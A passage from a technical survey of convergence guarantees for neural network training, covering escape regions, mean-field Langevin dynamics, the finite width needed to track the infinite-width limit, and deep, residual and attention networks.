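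Peyré's deliberately informal survey of optimal transport in machine learning states the ReLU theorem for a finite training set and any initial distribution with a density. Neither proof covers a statement this general, and a density alone is not enough. Suppose every input has a 1 in the same entry, and all neurons start in a small ball around the inner weight vector that is −1 for this entry and 0 for the others. If the ball is small enough, every neuron is inactive on the whole training set, so the gradient is zero and the network never learns.

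### Experiments with a handful of neurons

Chizat and Bach tested how many neurons the result needs in practice. Their first problem was sparse deconvolution, the recovery of a few spikes from a blurred and noisy signal. Each particle has a position on a circle and a weight, and adds a blurred spike at that position, scaled by the weight. The signal contained five spikes, and the particles started on an even grid with weight zero. Training failed with 6 particles and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

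The number of particles needed depended on their starting weights. When all weights started at 1, 15 particles were too few but 30 were enough. When the particles started on two grids, one with weights of 1 and the other with weights of −1, 10 were enough. This fits the extra step in the proof for partially 1-homogeneous neurons. If every weight starts positive but escaping requires a negative one, some particle has to stay near a point where ∇g = 0 while its weight passes through zero. With few particles, none may be close enough.

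The second problem was to learn a ReLU teacher with 4 neurons from Gaussian inputs. The student's neurons started on a small sphere, and the student was trained by stochastic gradient descent on its usual parameters. Students with 10 and 100 neurons matched the teacher, but a student with 5 neurons did not.

Chizat and Bach also trained ReLU and sigmoid students in 100 dimensions on teachers with 20 neurons, over several random runs for each width. Students needed only slightly more neurons than the teacher to reach a global minimum, within the accuracy of the optimization. Training only the outer weights from the same starting positions is a convex problem, but it gave much higher losses at the same widths.

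These students are finite and the ReLU ones use the non-differentiable parameters, so the theorems do not cover them. The trapping argument partly explains their success, because it also works for finite networks. When training passes close to a bad stationary distribution, one neuron in the trap is enough to drive training away from it. If each of m neurons is in the trap independently with probability p, the probability that none is there is (1 − p)^m, which is about 0.5% for p = 0.1 and m = 50. But the theorems give no lower bound on p, and the experiments only used targets that a small model could represent.

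### Escape regions

Petit and colleagues separate the general part of the argument from the part that depends on the activation function. They allow networks with several outputs, so the outer weight a is a vector and F′(μ)(a, w) = a·g(w), where g is also vector-valued.

An escape region for a distribution μ is a set A of neuron positions that contains an open ball and has the following property for some ε, η > 0. As long as the distribution stays within W2 distance ε of μ, every neuron that starts in A keeps F′(μ_t) ≤ −η at its current position. If every non-optimal distribution has an escape region and μ_0 has full support, meaning that every open ball contains some of its mass, then any W2 limit of the flow is a global minimum. The proof is short:

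1. Suppose that μ_t converges in W2 to a non-optimal μ with escape region A. From some time t_0 onwards, μ_t is within ε of μ.
2. The outer weight of a neuron moves with velocity −g(w), so |a|²/2 changes at the rate −a·g(w) = −F′(μ_t)(a, w). For neurons that are in A at time t_0, this rate is at least η, so |a|² is at least 2η(t − t_0) at time t.
3. The flow up to time t_0 is continuous with a continuous inverse, so μ_{t_0} still has full support. A therefore contains a positive fraction p of the neurons.
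4. The average of |a|² is at least 2ηp(t − t_0), which grows without bound. Convergence in W2 would keep it bounded.

The network with neurons a tanh(wx) from the previous section has a simple escape region. It is stuck if all its neurons are at (0, 0), where F′(μ)(a, w) = −a tanh(w). Let A be the set of neurons with a ≥ 1 and w ≥ 1, and let ε = 1. While the distribution is within ε of the stuck one, the average q of a tanh(w) is at most 1/2, so the residual 1 − q is at least 1/2. Both a and w can then only increase for neurons in A, and F′(μ_t) is at most −½ tanh(1) ≈ −0.38 on A. If 1% of the neurons are in A, the average of a² would exceed 1 after a time of about 130 if the distribution stayed this close, so it must have left the neighbourhood by then.

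The original theorem for 2-homogeneous neurons requires the initial distribution to be confined to a ball, which rules out full support. Petit and colleagues therefore prove that the flow exists, is unique and depends continuously on the initial distribution whenever that distribution is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. This includes the Gaussian initial distributions often used in practice. Large neurons react more strongly to changes in the others, so two nearby flows can separate by a factor of order e^(C|θ|t) at position θ. Gaussian tails shrink like e^(−c|θ|²), which is fast enough to compensate at any finite time.

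### A gap in the bounded case

The proof still needs an escape region for every non-optimal distribution. For bounded activations and one output, the natural choice is the set where a ≥ r and g(w) ≤ −η. Petit and colleagues found that the original proof of this step was incomplete. The step requires the norm of the gradient of g to be at least some positive constant on the whole boundary of the region where g ≤ −η, so that neurons cannot leave the region when the distribution changes slightly.

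When this boundary extends to infinity, no such lower bound exists. Far from the origin, g(w) depends almost only on the direction of w. On a sphere of radius r, the distance between points in two given directions is proportional to r, so the slope of g along the sphere shrinks like 1/r. Any disturbance of fixed size, however small, therefore exceeds the slope when r is large enough.

The corrected proof multiplies both ∇g and its change by |w|. The product |w||∇g(w)| stays above a positive constant on the distant part of the boundary. Petit and colleagues add the assumption that |w| times the change in ∇g tends to zero, uniformly in w, as the distribution approaches μ. The velocity then points into the region along the entire boundary. They verify the new assumption for sigmoid, tanh and softsign (z/(1 + |z|)), provided the inputs have a continuous density that decays fast enough. They also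 use this decay to repair a second gap, because the finite moments assumed in the original paper do not guarantee that g has the required limit at infinity.

### GELU, SiLU and several outputs

GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of the ReLU, but neither is homogeneous. Doubling the input of SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)), from 1 to 2 multiplies its output by 2.41, while doubling the input from 10 to 20 multiplies the output by 2.0001. The activation is therefore almost homogeneous for large weights, where Petit and colleagues place the escape region. This region consists of neurons whose |a| and |w| are both large and of comparable size and whose directions make F′(μ) clearly negative. If either |a| or |w| is much larger than the other, the smaller one grows proportionally faster, so their ratio stays bounded and both grow exponentially.

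Networks with several outputs and bounded activations are harder to analyze. With one output, the sign of a is fixed while it grows, so w always descends the same function, either g or −g. When there are several outputs, a can change direction as w moves, which changes the function a·g(w) that w descends.

The third construction controls this rotation near a position w* where |g(w)|² has a non-degenerate local maximum, meaning that its Hessian there has only negative eigenvalues. For a neuron with inner weights w* and an outer weight a pointing along −g(w*), the function that w descends has a strict local minimum at w*. This minimum moves as a turns. When |a| is large, a turns slowly, at a speed proportional to 1/|a|, and the force pulling w back to the minimum is proportional to |a|, so w follows it. The escape region is a thin tube around these positions.

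| Escape region | Activations | Outputs | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a large, g(w) ≤ −η | sigmoid, tanh, softsign | one | continuous, fast-decaying density |
| a and w both large | GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU, softplus, logsigmoid | any number | density |
| a large, w near a maximum of \|g\|² | sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, Mish, softplus, logsigmoid | any number | finite training sets allowed |

All three results cover squared error and cross-entropy. Only the third applies to an actual training set, but it has the demanding condition that |g|² must have a non-degenerate maximum for every non-optimal distribution. The tanh network violates this condition. With all neurons at (0, 0), g(w) = −tanh(w), so |g| rises towards 1 as |w| grows but never reaches a maximum. As shown above, this distribution still has an escape region, but not one given by a non-degenerate maximum. Petit and colleagues describe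 the case of bounded activations and several outputs as a major open question.

The first two constructions require regular values instead. Sard-type theorems guarantee these for the output of a single neuron on a single input under mild conditions, but g averages such outputs over the data and may not inherit the property. Petit and colleagues therefore assume that regular values exist. They expect that the full-support condition could be relaxed, for example to sufficient support in the inner weights when the activation is bounded and there is one output.

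Convergence in W2 also remains an assumption. If the flow converges in W2 from a sub-Gaussian initial distribution with full support, and every non-optimal distribution has an escape region, then for any ε > 0 there is a width m_0 beyond which gradient flow on the finite network ends within ε of the lowest possible loss. The starting positions of the finite networks must approach the initial distribution in W2 as the width grows. The proof gives no formula for m_0 and no bound on the training time.

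## Convergence rates and the width a real network needs

The theorem that noiseless training can converge only to a global minimum does not bound the time T that an infinitely wide network needs to bring its loss close to the minimum. It also does not bound the width m that a finite network needs to still follow the infinite one at time T. Small differences between the two networks can grow exponentially during training, so a long T may require an enormous m. Adding noise gives a bound on T, and a closer analysis of how the differences grow gives a bound on m.

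### Noise and the free energy

Perturbed gradient descent adds noise only when the gradient is small. Noisy gradient descent adds it to every neuron at every step, together with weight decay:

θ_j ← θ_j − η(∇F′(μ_m)(θ_j) + λθ_j) + √(2ητ) g_j

Here g_j is a fresh standard Gaussian vector, λ is the weight decay strength, and the temperature τ sets the noise strength. In the limit of large width and small steps, training follows mean-field Langevin dynamics.

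Noise moves neurons, on average, from crowded positions to emptier ones. It adds the diffusion term τΔμ_t to the continuity equation. Since Δμ = div(μ∇log μ), this is equivalent to giving each neuron an extra velocity −τ∇log μ_t(θ). The total velocity is −∇[V_t(θ) + τ log μ_t(θ)], where V_t = F′(μ_t) + λ‖θ‖²/2. Up to a constant, the expression in brackets is the first variation of the free energy

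F_τ(μ) = F(μ) + (λ/2)∫‖θ‖²μ(dθ) + τ∫μ log μ.

The last integral is minus the entropy of μ, and the entropy is larger when μ is more spread out. Noisy training is therefore steepest descent of the free energy in W2.

In 2018, Mei and colleagues proved that this flow converges to the unique minimiser of the free energy. The reasons are as follows.

1. **Uniqueness.** F is convex in μ, the weight decay term is linear, and ∫μ log μ is strictly convex. If there were two minimisers, their mixture would have a lower free energy than either.
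2. **No other stationary distribution.** The free energy stops falling only when V + τ log μ is constant wherever μ has neurons. Because noise puts some neurons everywhere, it must be constant everywhere, and for a convex functional that is the condition for a global minimum.
3. **No escape to infinity.** Weight decay pulls distant neurons back, so the distribution has a limit, and by step 2 this limit is the minimiser.

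Because noise leaves no position without neurons, the argument needs neither homogeneous neurons nor a special initial distribution.

The minimiser μ* of the free energy is a Gibbs distribution, μ* ∝ e^(−V*/τ), where V* is the function V evaluated at μ*. Its loss is not the lowest possible, but the gap shrinks as τ and λ go to zero.

### An exponential rate

The rate depends on how strongly the flow is pushed when it is far from its goal. For two distributions μ and ν, the relative entropy KL(μ|ν) is the average of log(μ/ν) over μ, and the relative Fisher information I(μ|ν) is the average of ‖∇log(μ/ν)‖² over μ. The distribution ν satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant ρ > 0 if, for every μ,

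KL(μ|ν) ≤ I(μ|ν)/(2ρ).

If μ differs a lot from ν, then log(μ/ν) must have a noticeable slope. For a Gaussian ν with variance s², the constant ρ is 1/s². Taking μ to be ν shifted by c gives KL = c²/(2s²) and I = c²/s⁴, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. If ν has two well-separated peaks, ρ is tiny, because μ can put the wrong share of its mass in each peak while log(μ/ν) is almost flat on both.

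Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently found the same short proof of exponential convergence. For each μ, let ν_μ be the Gibbs distribution proportional to e^(−V/τ), where V is computed at μ. The proof assumes that every ν_μ satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant ρ.

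1. The velocity of a neuron equals −τ∇log(μ_t/ν_t), where ν_t is the Gibbs distribution for μ_t. The free energy therefore falls at the rate τ²I(μ_t|ν_t).
2. By the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, this rate is at least 2ρτ²KL(μ_t|ν_t).
3. Convexity of F gives F_τ(μ) − F_τ(μ*) ≤ ∫V dμ − ∫V dμ* + τ∫μ log μ − τ∫μ* log μ*. The right-hand side equals τKL(μ|ν_μ) − τKL(μ*|ν_μ), which is at most τKL(μ|ν_μ).
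4. The excess free energy therefore falls at a rate of at least 2ρτ times its own size, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2ρτt).

For a finite training set, Nitanda and colleagues show that τKL(μ|ν_μ) is also the gap between the free energy and a computable lower bound on its minimum. So one can estimate how far the free energy is above its minimum without knowing the minimum.

The assumption holds for smooth neurons with bounded output. For the logistic loss and neurons whose output is at most K in absolute value, Chizat obtains ρ ≥ (λ/τ)e^(−2K/τ). The weight decay alone would give a Gaussian with constant λ/τ. The loss changes the exponent by at most K/τ in either direction, so it multiplies the constant by at least e^(−2K/τ).

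Neurons with unbounded output are harder to cover. In the linear example with output aw, V equals −(1 − p)aw + λ(a² + w²)/2, where p is the network's output. If 1 − p is greater than λ, V goes to minus infinity along the line a = w, and no Gibbs distribution exists. The assumption therefore requires λ > 1 at p = 0, but weight decay that strong makes zero the optimal output when there is no noise. Chizat's theorem also doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks, because their neurons are neither bounded nor smooth.

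### What weak noise costs

The bound on ρ shrinks exponentially as the temperature τ falls. With K = 1 and λ = 0.1, the guaranteed time for the excess free energy to fall by a factor of e is 37 at τ = 1 and 2.4 billion at τ = 0.1. The dependence on temperature is worse with finite steps. Nitanda and colleagues' bound on the number of steps needed to get within ε of the minimum is about log(1/ε)/(ερ²τ²), which squares the exponential factor.

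The dynamics themselves can be slow, as the earlier cosine example shows. Its activation function is periodic, so neuron positions lie on a circle and no weight decay is needed. All neurons sit at position 0, and the loss is 1/2. To lower it, neurons have to reach π, but F′(μ) rises by 1.125 on the way. Noise eventually carries them over this barrier, and the time this takes grows roughly like e^(1.125/τ).

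| Temperature | Loss at the minimum of the free energy | Typical time for a neuron to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | about 10⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | about 10⁴⁹ |

Noise thus frees a network that plain gradient flow leaves stuck for ever, but a small final loss takes an astronomically long time.

Convergence is still slow with annealing, which lowers the temperature during training. Chizat assumes that ρ is at least of order e^(−α*/τ) and sets τ = α/log t with α > α*. The distribution then stays close to the minimiser of the free energy at the current temperature, and the loss including weight decay converges to its lowest value with an error of order (log log t)/(log t). If the constant in this bound were 1, reaching an error of 0.1 would take a time of about 3 × 10¹⁵, and an error of 0.05 about 10³⁹. The temperature cannot be lowered faster in general, because convergence can then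 fail even when the neurons do not interact.

Particular problems can be much easier. In one experiment, Chizat used 50 particles to match a distribution of ten random points on a two-dimensional torus, with a temperature proportional to 1/(t + 1). The temperature fell far faster than the theory allows, yet after 800 iterations the annealed runs consistently had a lower loss than runs without noise, which got stuck in poorer local minima. Chizat also notes that the analysis does not capture the structure that makes noiseless training converge in practice.

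### Finite networks with noise

These rates hold for infinite width. In a network of m neurons trained with noise, the parameters jointly follow an ordinary diffusion with stationary density proportional to e^(−mF_m/τ), where F_m includes weight decay. Because of the factor m in the exponent, the simple argument used to bound ρ would give a constant that shrinks exponentially with width.

Convexity of F in μ avoids this. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality* (2024) proves a logarithmic Sobolev inequality for the stationary distribution of the finite system, with a constant that does not depend on the number of neurons. Two 2025 papers, *A criterion on the free energy for log-Sobolev inequalities* and *Large-scale concentration and relaxation for mean-field Langevin particle systems*, relate such inequalities for finite systems of interacting particles to properties of the mean-field limit.

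Noise also keeps a finite network close to the infinite one, because it continually erases the effect of earlier deviations before they accumulate. Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that the error due to finite width stays bounded for all time and vanishes as the number of neurons grows. Their error bound contained the logarithmic Sobolev constant, so it could become exponentially large at low temperature. In *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025), Nitanda, Lee and colleagues sharpened the main inequality of that proof for neural networks.

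With noise, then, a long training run no longer requires an enormous width. But the run itself may have to be exponentially long.

### How fast errors grow without noise

Without noise, the standard tool is the coupling argument described earlier, which compares each neuron with a counterpart in the infinite network. Grönwall's inequality then gives an error bound that grows exponentially with the training time T. In suitable units of time, the squared difference between the outputs of the two networks is at most of order e^T/m, where m is the width of the finite network.

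The factor e^T is about 22,000 at T = 10. If the constants are 1 and the squared difference has to stay below 0.01, the bound requires 100 neurons at T = 0, 2.2 million at T = 10 and 49 billion at T = 20. The bound is useful if T is at most a constant multiple of log d, because e^(C log d) = d^C is polynomial in d. If T grows like a power of d, the required width is exponential in a power of d.

Single-index models show when training takes that long. The label in such a model depends on the input x through one direction, y = φ(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and x is standard Gaussian. The function φ can be expanded in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. The first ones after the constant are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The information exponent k* is the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero coefficient. It is 1 for φ(z) = z + z²,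 2 for φ(z) = z² and 4 for φ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

Suppose a neuron has a unit weight vector w and alignment α = w·u. The average product of the degree-k Hermite polynomials of w·x and u·x is proportional to α^k. For small α, the correlation between the neuron and the labels is therefore of order α^(k*), and gradient flow increases α at a rate of order α^(k*−1). In high dimension d, a random weight vector has an alignment of about 1/√d. If α′ = α^(k*−1), the neuron aligns in a time of order 1 for k* = 1, ½ log d for k* = 2, and about d^((k*−2)/2)/(k* − 2) for larger k*.

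If the low-degree coefficients do not vanish, learning can be quick. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, study networks whose outer weights learn much faster than their inner weights. They find, partly by proof and partly by heuristic calculation, that such a network typically learns the polynomial parts of φ one degree at a time, within a time that does not depend on d. This order fails when φ has neither a constant nor a linear part. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026) studies similar stepwise learning but leaves all-time bounds on the finite-width error to later work.

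### Polynomial width for a long training run

The Grönwall bound assumes that every error grows at the highest possible rate throughout training. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, instead follow the error of each neuron separately. To first order, three effects change it:

- **Curvature.** The error grows in directions in which F′(μ_t) curves downward at the neuron's position and shrinks where F′(μ_t) curves upward.
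- **Interaction.** The errors of the other neurons change the network's output, and the response to that change tends to cancel their combined effect.
- **Sampling.** The finite network keeps receiving a new error of order 1/√m, up to factors that depend on d.

For a single-index model, the curvature effect is much weaker than the bound from Grönwall's inequality. If α′ = α^(k*−1), a small error δ in α obeys δ′ = (k* − 1)α^(k*−2)δ = (k* − 1)(α′/α)δ, so δ is proportional to α^(k*−1). While α is small, the neuron moves slowly, but the error also grows slowly. The table shows the result for d = 10,000, where α grows from 0.01 to 1. Its last column uses the largest growth rate, k* − 1, throughout.

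| k* | Time to align | Growth of the error | Growth by Grönwall's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 99 | 10⁴ | 10⁸⁶ |
| 4 | 5,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁶⁵¹⁴ |

This calculation ignores the interaction between neurons, which can be harmful even though it tends to cancel errors. One neuron may amplify its error while it leaves a saddle and then pass it on to a neuron that leaves later and amplifies it again. A long chain of such transfers could produce exponential growth although no single neuron amplifies much. The general theorem of Glasgow and colleagues rules this out with conditions on the infinite network, whose labels come from a teacher:

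- **Local strong convexity.** Near each teacher neuron, F′(μ_t) curves upward in every direction along the sphere, by at least a constant times the square root of the excess loss. Student neurons that arrive there therefore lose their errors. This can hold only if the teacher consists of separate neurons and not, for example, of a continuous ring of them.
- **Stability.** Moving one neuron slightly at any time changes its later position by at most a polynomial factor in d and T. In addition, the average effect of one neuron's error on the neurons that have not yet reached the teacher is at most of order 1/T.
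- **Symmetry.** For any two teacher neurons, some rotation takes one to the other and leaves the teacher, the inputs and the initial distribution unchanged. Orthogonal teacher neurons with equal weights satisfy this, as do two such neurons at any angle and an evenly spaced ring.

The theorem also requires that the teacher's complexity not grow with d. For example, the teacher can have a fixed number of neurons. Under these conditions, the error of the finite network up to time T is at most a polynomial in d and T, divided by the square root of the smaller of the width and the number of training examples.

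The main application is a single-index model with k* ≥ 4. The student's activation function is φ, an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients. The neurons start uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, stay on it and have no outer weights. Glasgow and colleagues prove that the infinitely wide network reaches a loss of δ² in time of order d^((k*−2)/2)δ^(−(k*−1)). If d is large enough, a network of finite width m trained on n examples follows it and reaches a squared error of at most 3δ², provided that m ≥ d^(13k*) and n ≥ d^(11k*).

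This was the first proof that networks of polynomial width can follow the mean-field limit for a time that is polynomial in d. But the powers are so large that for k* = 4 and d = 10,000, the theorem requires 10²⁰⁸ neurons and 10¹⁷⁶ examples. Grönwall's inequality would require far more neurons, a number with about 13,000 digits, but no real network could have even 10²⁰⁸.

Glasgow and colleagues do not think all their conditions are necessary. They believe polynomial stability of individual neurons usually is, but they call the need for the averaged condition "mysterious". The symmetry condition lets them use one measure of the total error throughout training, and they expect a proof without it to need a measure that changes over time. To look for a counterexample, they compared networks of width m with much wider ones on a range of targets, including some that violate the conditions. They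 found none, as in every case the squared difference between the outputs fell at least as fast as 1/m once m was large enough.

The restriction to the unit sphere matters more. If neurons are homogeneous and free to grow, Glasgow and colleagues expect the infinite network to learn the target in a time of order d^((k*−2)/k*). For k* = 4 and d = 10,000, that is about 100 instead of several thousand. The infinite network does this by amplifying the rare neurons that start with an alignment of at least d^(−1/k*), or 0.1 in this case. Only about one random neuron in 10²³ starts that well aligned, so a real network contains none and learns slowly. The noiseless convergence proof also relies on the growth of a small, well-placed fraction of neurons. The infinite network can therefore reach a global minimum through a mechanism that no real network has.

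### When the loss falls fast enough

Glasgow and Bruna's *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* replaces the conditions on the teacher with a condition on the speed of training. Let L_t be the excess loss of the infinite network at time t. The argument has four parts.

1. **Curvature follows the loss.** The second derivative of F′(μ_t) at a neuron is the average of the residual times the second derivative of the neuron's output. It is therefore at most C√L_t for some constant C.
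2. **Limited amplification.** Errors grow by at most a factor of e^(CS), where S is the integral of √L_t over all time. If L_t = (1 + t)⁻⁴, S is 1 and the factor is e^C, however long training lasts. On a plateau, where L_t stays constant, the factor grows exponentially with the plateau's length.
3. **Drift without effect.** The sampling error keeps pushing the neurons, so their distance from their twins can still grow like t/√m. But most of this drift is in directions that hardly change the output.
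4. **A stopping point.** The proof follows the two networks until a time of order m^(1/6). After that, the loss of the finite network cannot rise, so its output stays close to the target.

If L_t falls at least as fast as t^(−c) for some c > 2, the squared difference between the outputs stays below a polynomial in d times m^(−min(1, c/6)) for all time. Halving this bound takes four times as many neurons when c = 3 and twice as many when c ≥ 6. The result also allows the infinite network to spend a time of order log d on a plateau first. A finite network can then reach a loss of ε with a number of neurons, training examples and steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

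The condition on L_t also implies that μ_t converges, which the noiseless theorem assumes. If S is finite, the neurons travel a finite distance on average, so μ_t converges in W2 to a limit with zero excess loss.

The theorem covers smooth activation functions and fixed outer weights. Glasgow and Bruna believe it extends to trained outer weights but have not checked every detail. It does not replace the 2025 result, because training on a single-index model with k* ≥ 4 spends time of order d^((k*−2)/2) on a plateau, and the width bound is exponential in the length of the plateau. But the theorem allows teachers with a continuous distribution of neurons, which local strong convexity excludes.

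The remaining step is to show that the infinite network's loss falls faster than t⁻². Glasgow and Bruna measured the loss on several synthetic problems and found that it often falls this fast when the teacher's distribution is smooth enough. They also cite a 2026 proof of polynomial rates for mean-field ReLU networks, but that proof is local and assumes a smooth optimal distribution.

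## Deep networks, residual networks and attention

Most of the guarantees so far concern networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer. Adding layers removes a property that each approach relies on. Landscape analysis relies on every saddle having a direction of negative curvature, and mean-field theory relies on the loss being convex in the distribution of neurons.

### What depth takes away

A network with two hidden layers of one tanh neuron each has three weights and computes c tanh(b tanh(a)) on an input of 1. If the label is also 1, the squared loss near the origin is about 1/2 − abc. The origin is therefore as flat a saddle as in the linear network abc, and each further layer makes it flatter. Theorems about escaping strict saddles do not cover it because the Hessian there is zero. Proving that a deep network has no spurious minima therefore does not by itself show that training reaches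 a global minimum.

In deep networks, the mean-field loss is no longer convex in the distributions of neurons. Suppose a network has two linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by the average weight of its neurons. If these averages are p and q, the network computes pqx. Networks with p = q = 1 and with p = q = −1 both compute x, but mixing their neurons half and half in each layer gives p = q = 0, so the mixture outputs 0. If the target is x, both original networks have zero loss and the mixture has positive loss. Proofs for shallow networks use convexity to show that if the distribution of neurons is not optimal, adding a neuron at some position would lower the loss. Proofs for deep networks have to show this in another way.

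### One wide layer and a pyramid after it

Nguyen and Hein found conditions under which almost all local minima of a deep nonlinear network are global. Petit and colleagues summarise the theorem's main conditions as squared error, distinct training inputs, a strictly monotone analytic activation such as tanh or sigmoid, one sufficiently wide hidden layer, and a pyramidal tail, in which no later layer is wider than the one before it. ReLU is excluded because an analytic function must equal its Taylor series near every point.

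A short calculation shows the role of each condition. Let Φ be the matrix whose row i contains the wide layer's outputs on training example i. Consider a critical point where Φ has rank n and every weight matrix in the tail has full rank. The error signal of a layer on an example is the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's inputs.

1. The gradient with respect to the weights just after the wide layer is a sum over examples of the next layer's error signal times row i of Φ. The gradient is zero and the rows are linearly independent, so this error signal is zero on every example.
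2. Backpropagation computes a layer's error signal by multiplying the next layer's signal by the transposed weight matrix, then by the slope of the activation. Tanh and sigmoid have positive slopes everywhere, so the product with the transposed matrix must already be zero.
3. Because the tail narrows, a transposed weight matrix of full rank maps only the zero vector to zero. The next layer's error signal is therefore zero too.
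4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to the output shows that every residual is zero, so the network fits the data exactly.

With n training examples, rank n requires at least n neurons in the wide layer, or n − 1 if the next layer has biases. A million examples therefore require about a million neurons in one layer.

The calculation assumes only that the gradient is zero, so it also applies to saddles. Every saddle and every spurious minimum must lie where Φ or a tail matrix loses rank. At the spurious minimum in the earlier softplus example, all inner weights are zero, so the rows of Φ are identical and Φ has rank 1. The set of such weights has zero volume, but gradient flow from a whole neighbourhood of that minimum ends at a positive loss. "Almost all" therefore refers to the minima, and does not imply that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost all starting points.

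A guarantee for training itself requires more width. According to the comparison in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Nguyen and Mondelli proved that gradient descent converges at a linear rate for networks of the same shape if the wide layer has about n² neurons. In their proof, the weights stay close to their initial values.

### A label for every neuron

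A neuron in a two-layer network is a point in a space of fixed dimension, but in a deeper network a neuron has one incoming weight for each neuron of the previous layer, so the dimension grows with the width. Pham and Nguyen, in *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*, avoid this problem with what they call a neuronal embedding. Each neuron in layer i has a label c_i, drawn at random from a fixed probability space, and a function w_i(c_{i−1}, c_i) gives the weight of the connection between neurons with those labels. The weights of a finite network are the values of these functions at the labels drawn for its neurons, so the same functions describe networks of every width.

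In the infinite-width limit, averages over labels replace the sums. The input of neuron c_i is

H_i(x, c_i) = E[w_i(C_{i−1}, c_i) σ(H_{i−1}(x, C_{i−1}))],

where C_{i−1} is a random label, and training changes the functions w_i through a system of differential equations.

Independent random initial weights are a problem in this limit. Pham and Nguyen note that they have a strong simplifying effect when the network has more than three layers of weights and zero initial biases. The formula for H_i suggests why. Averaging over independent weights gives every neuron in a middle layer the same input. If the next layer is also wide, the neurons receive the same averaged error signal as well, so they are indistinguishable. With three layers of weights, each neuron in the second hidden layer has its own single outgoing weight, which keeps the neurons different. Pham and Nguyen had earlier proved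 a global convergence guarantee for three layers with independent initial weights, but their guarantee for any depth requires correlated ones.

### Diversity in place of convexity

The any-depth result assumes that the initial weights are diverse in both directions. A random neuron in a middle layer has incoming weights, which are a function of the previous layer's labels, and outgoing weights, which are a function of the next layer's labels. The initial distribution of this pair must come arbitrarily close to every pair of square-integrable functions. The result also assumes that combinations of first-layer neurons can approximate any square-integrable function of the input, and that later activations preserve this ability. A bounded continuous activation preserves it as long as it is not constant.

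1. **Training preserves diversity.** Given the rest of the network, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights determine its activity and its error signal, and hence its motion. The pairs of weight functions therefore follow a flow that can run backwards. Whatever pair one looks for at a finite time, the flow leads back to some initial pair, and the initial distribution has neurons near it.
2. **Diversity carries approximation upwards.** If the outputs of one layer can combine into any function of x, and the incoming weights of the next layer take every form, then the inputs H_i(x, c_i) of the next layer come close to every function of x. The argument repeats up to the last hidden layer.
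3. **The last layer comes to rest.** The last layer's weight from neuron c changes at a rate equal to the average over the data of the output's error signal times the output of c. Pham and Nguyen assume that this rate tends to zero uniformly over the neurons. In the limit, the error signal is then uncorrelated with every function that the last hidden layer can produce, so its average given x is zero.
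4. **Zero error signal means optimality.** If the loss is convex in the prediction, no other prediction at x has a lower expected loss.

The proof uses convexity only in step 4, where the loss must be convex in a single number, not in a distribution of neurons. If x determines the label, the proof doesn't need convexity at all, provided the slope of the loss is zero only where the loss is zero.

Like the shallow theorems, the result assumes that the weights converge. It also requires bounded activations in the hidden layers, bounded inputs and a loss of bounded slope, so it covers tanh networks with a logistic loss but not ReLU networks or unbounded squared error. A finite network cannot come close to satisfying the diversity condition. If each neuron's vector of 1,000 incoming weights pointed in a random direction, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ of these vectors would lie within 60 degrees of a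 given direction.

Petit and colleagues cite a similar theorem for Elman networks, which process a sequence by feeding the hidden state from each step into the next. The population squared error tends to zero if the mean-field weights converge and the initialization meets certain assumptions.

### Residual networks with infinitely many layers

A residual layer adds a correction to its input, and this removes the flat saddle at the origin. Suppose that each layer computes x + a tanh(wx). With all weights zero, the network computes x. Small weights change the output by the sum of the products aw over the layers, times x. The loss therefore has negative curvature at this point, however many layers there are, unless the residual is uncorrelated with x. (Other flat saddles can remain, as the exactly solvable case described at the start showed.)

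If the corrections shrink as the number of layers grows, the state x_s follows a differential equation in the depth s, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The layer at depth s has its own distribution of neurons, and their average output is the velocity of x_s. This limit offers a substitute for convexity. Adding a little mass at θ in that layer changes the loss in proportion to the average of e_s·φ(θ; x_s) over the training examples, where e_s is the error signal at depth s. Suppose this average is zero for every θ at a single depth.

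- Solutions of a differential equation never merge, so different inputs still have different states x_s. If the neurons can approximate any function of the state, e_s must be zero on every example.
- The error signal obeys a linear differential equation in s. If it is zero at one depth, it is zero at all depths, including the output. With squared error, the network then fits the data.

Any network that does not fit the data therefore has a position in every layer where a neuron would lower the loss. Lu and colleagues based a mean-field analysis of deep residual networks on an argument of this kind. As in shallow networks, existing neurons may never reach the useful position, so the argument alone does not prove that training succeeds.

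Barboni, Peyré and Vialard use a form of optimal transport that moves neurons within a layer but not between layers to study the training of infinitely deep and wide residual networks. According to Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, only local guarantees exist for these networks. The guarantees require the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel to be bounded away from zero, and the results for deep transformers below need the same kind of condition.

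### Attention heads as neurons

A transformer processes a context, a sequence of vectors called tokens. In this and the next subsection, n is the number of tokens. In an attention layer, each head scores the tokens x_1, …, x_n by how well they match the last one, giving x_i the score Ax_n·x_i for a matrix A. The head then averages the tokens using softmax weights, where each token's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and multiplies the average by a second matrix V. The layer's output is the average over m heads.

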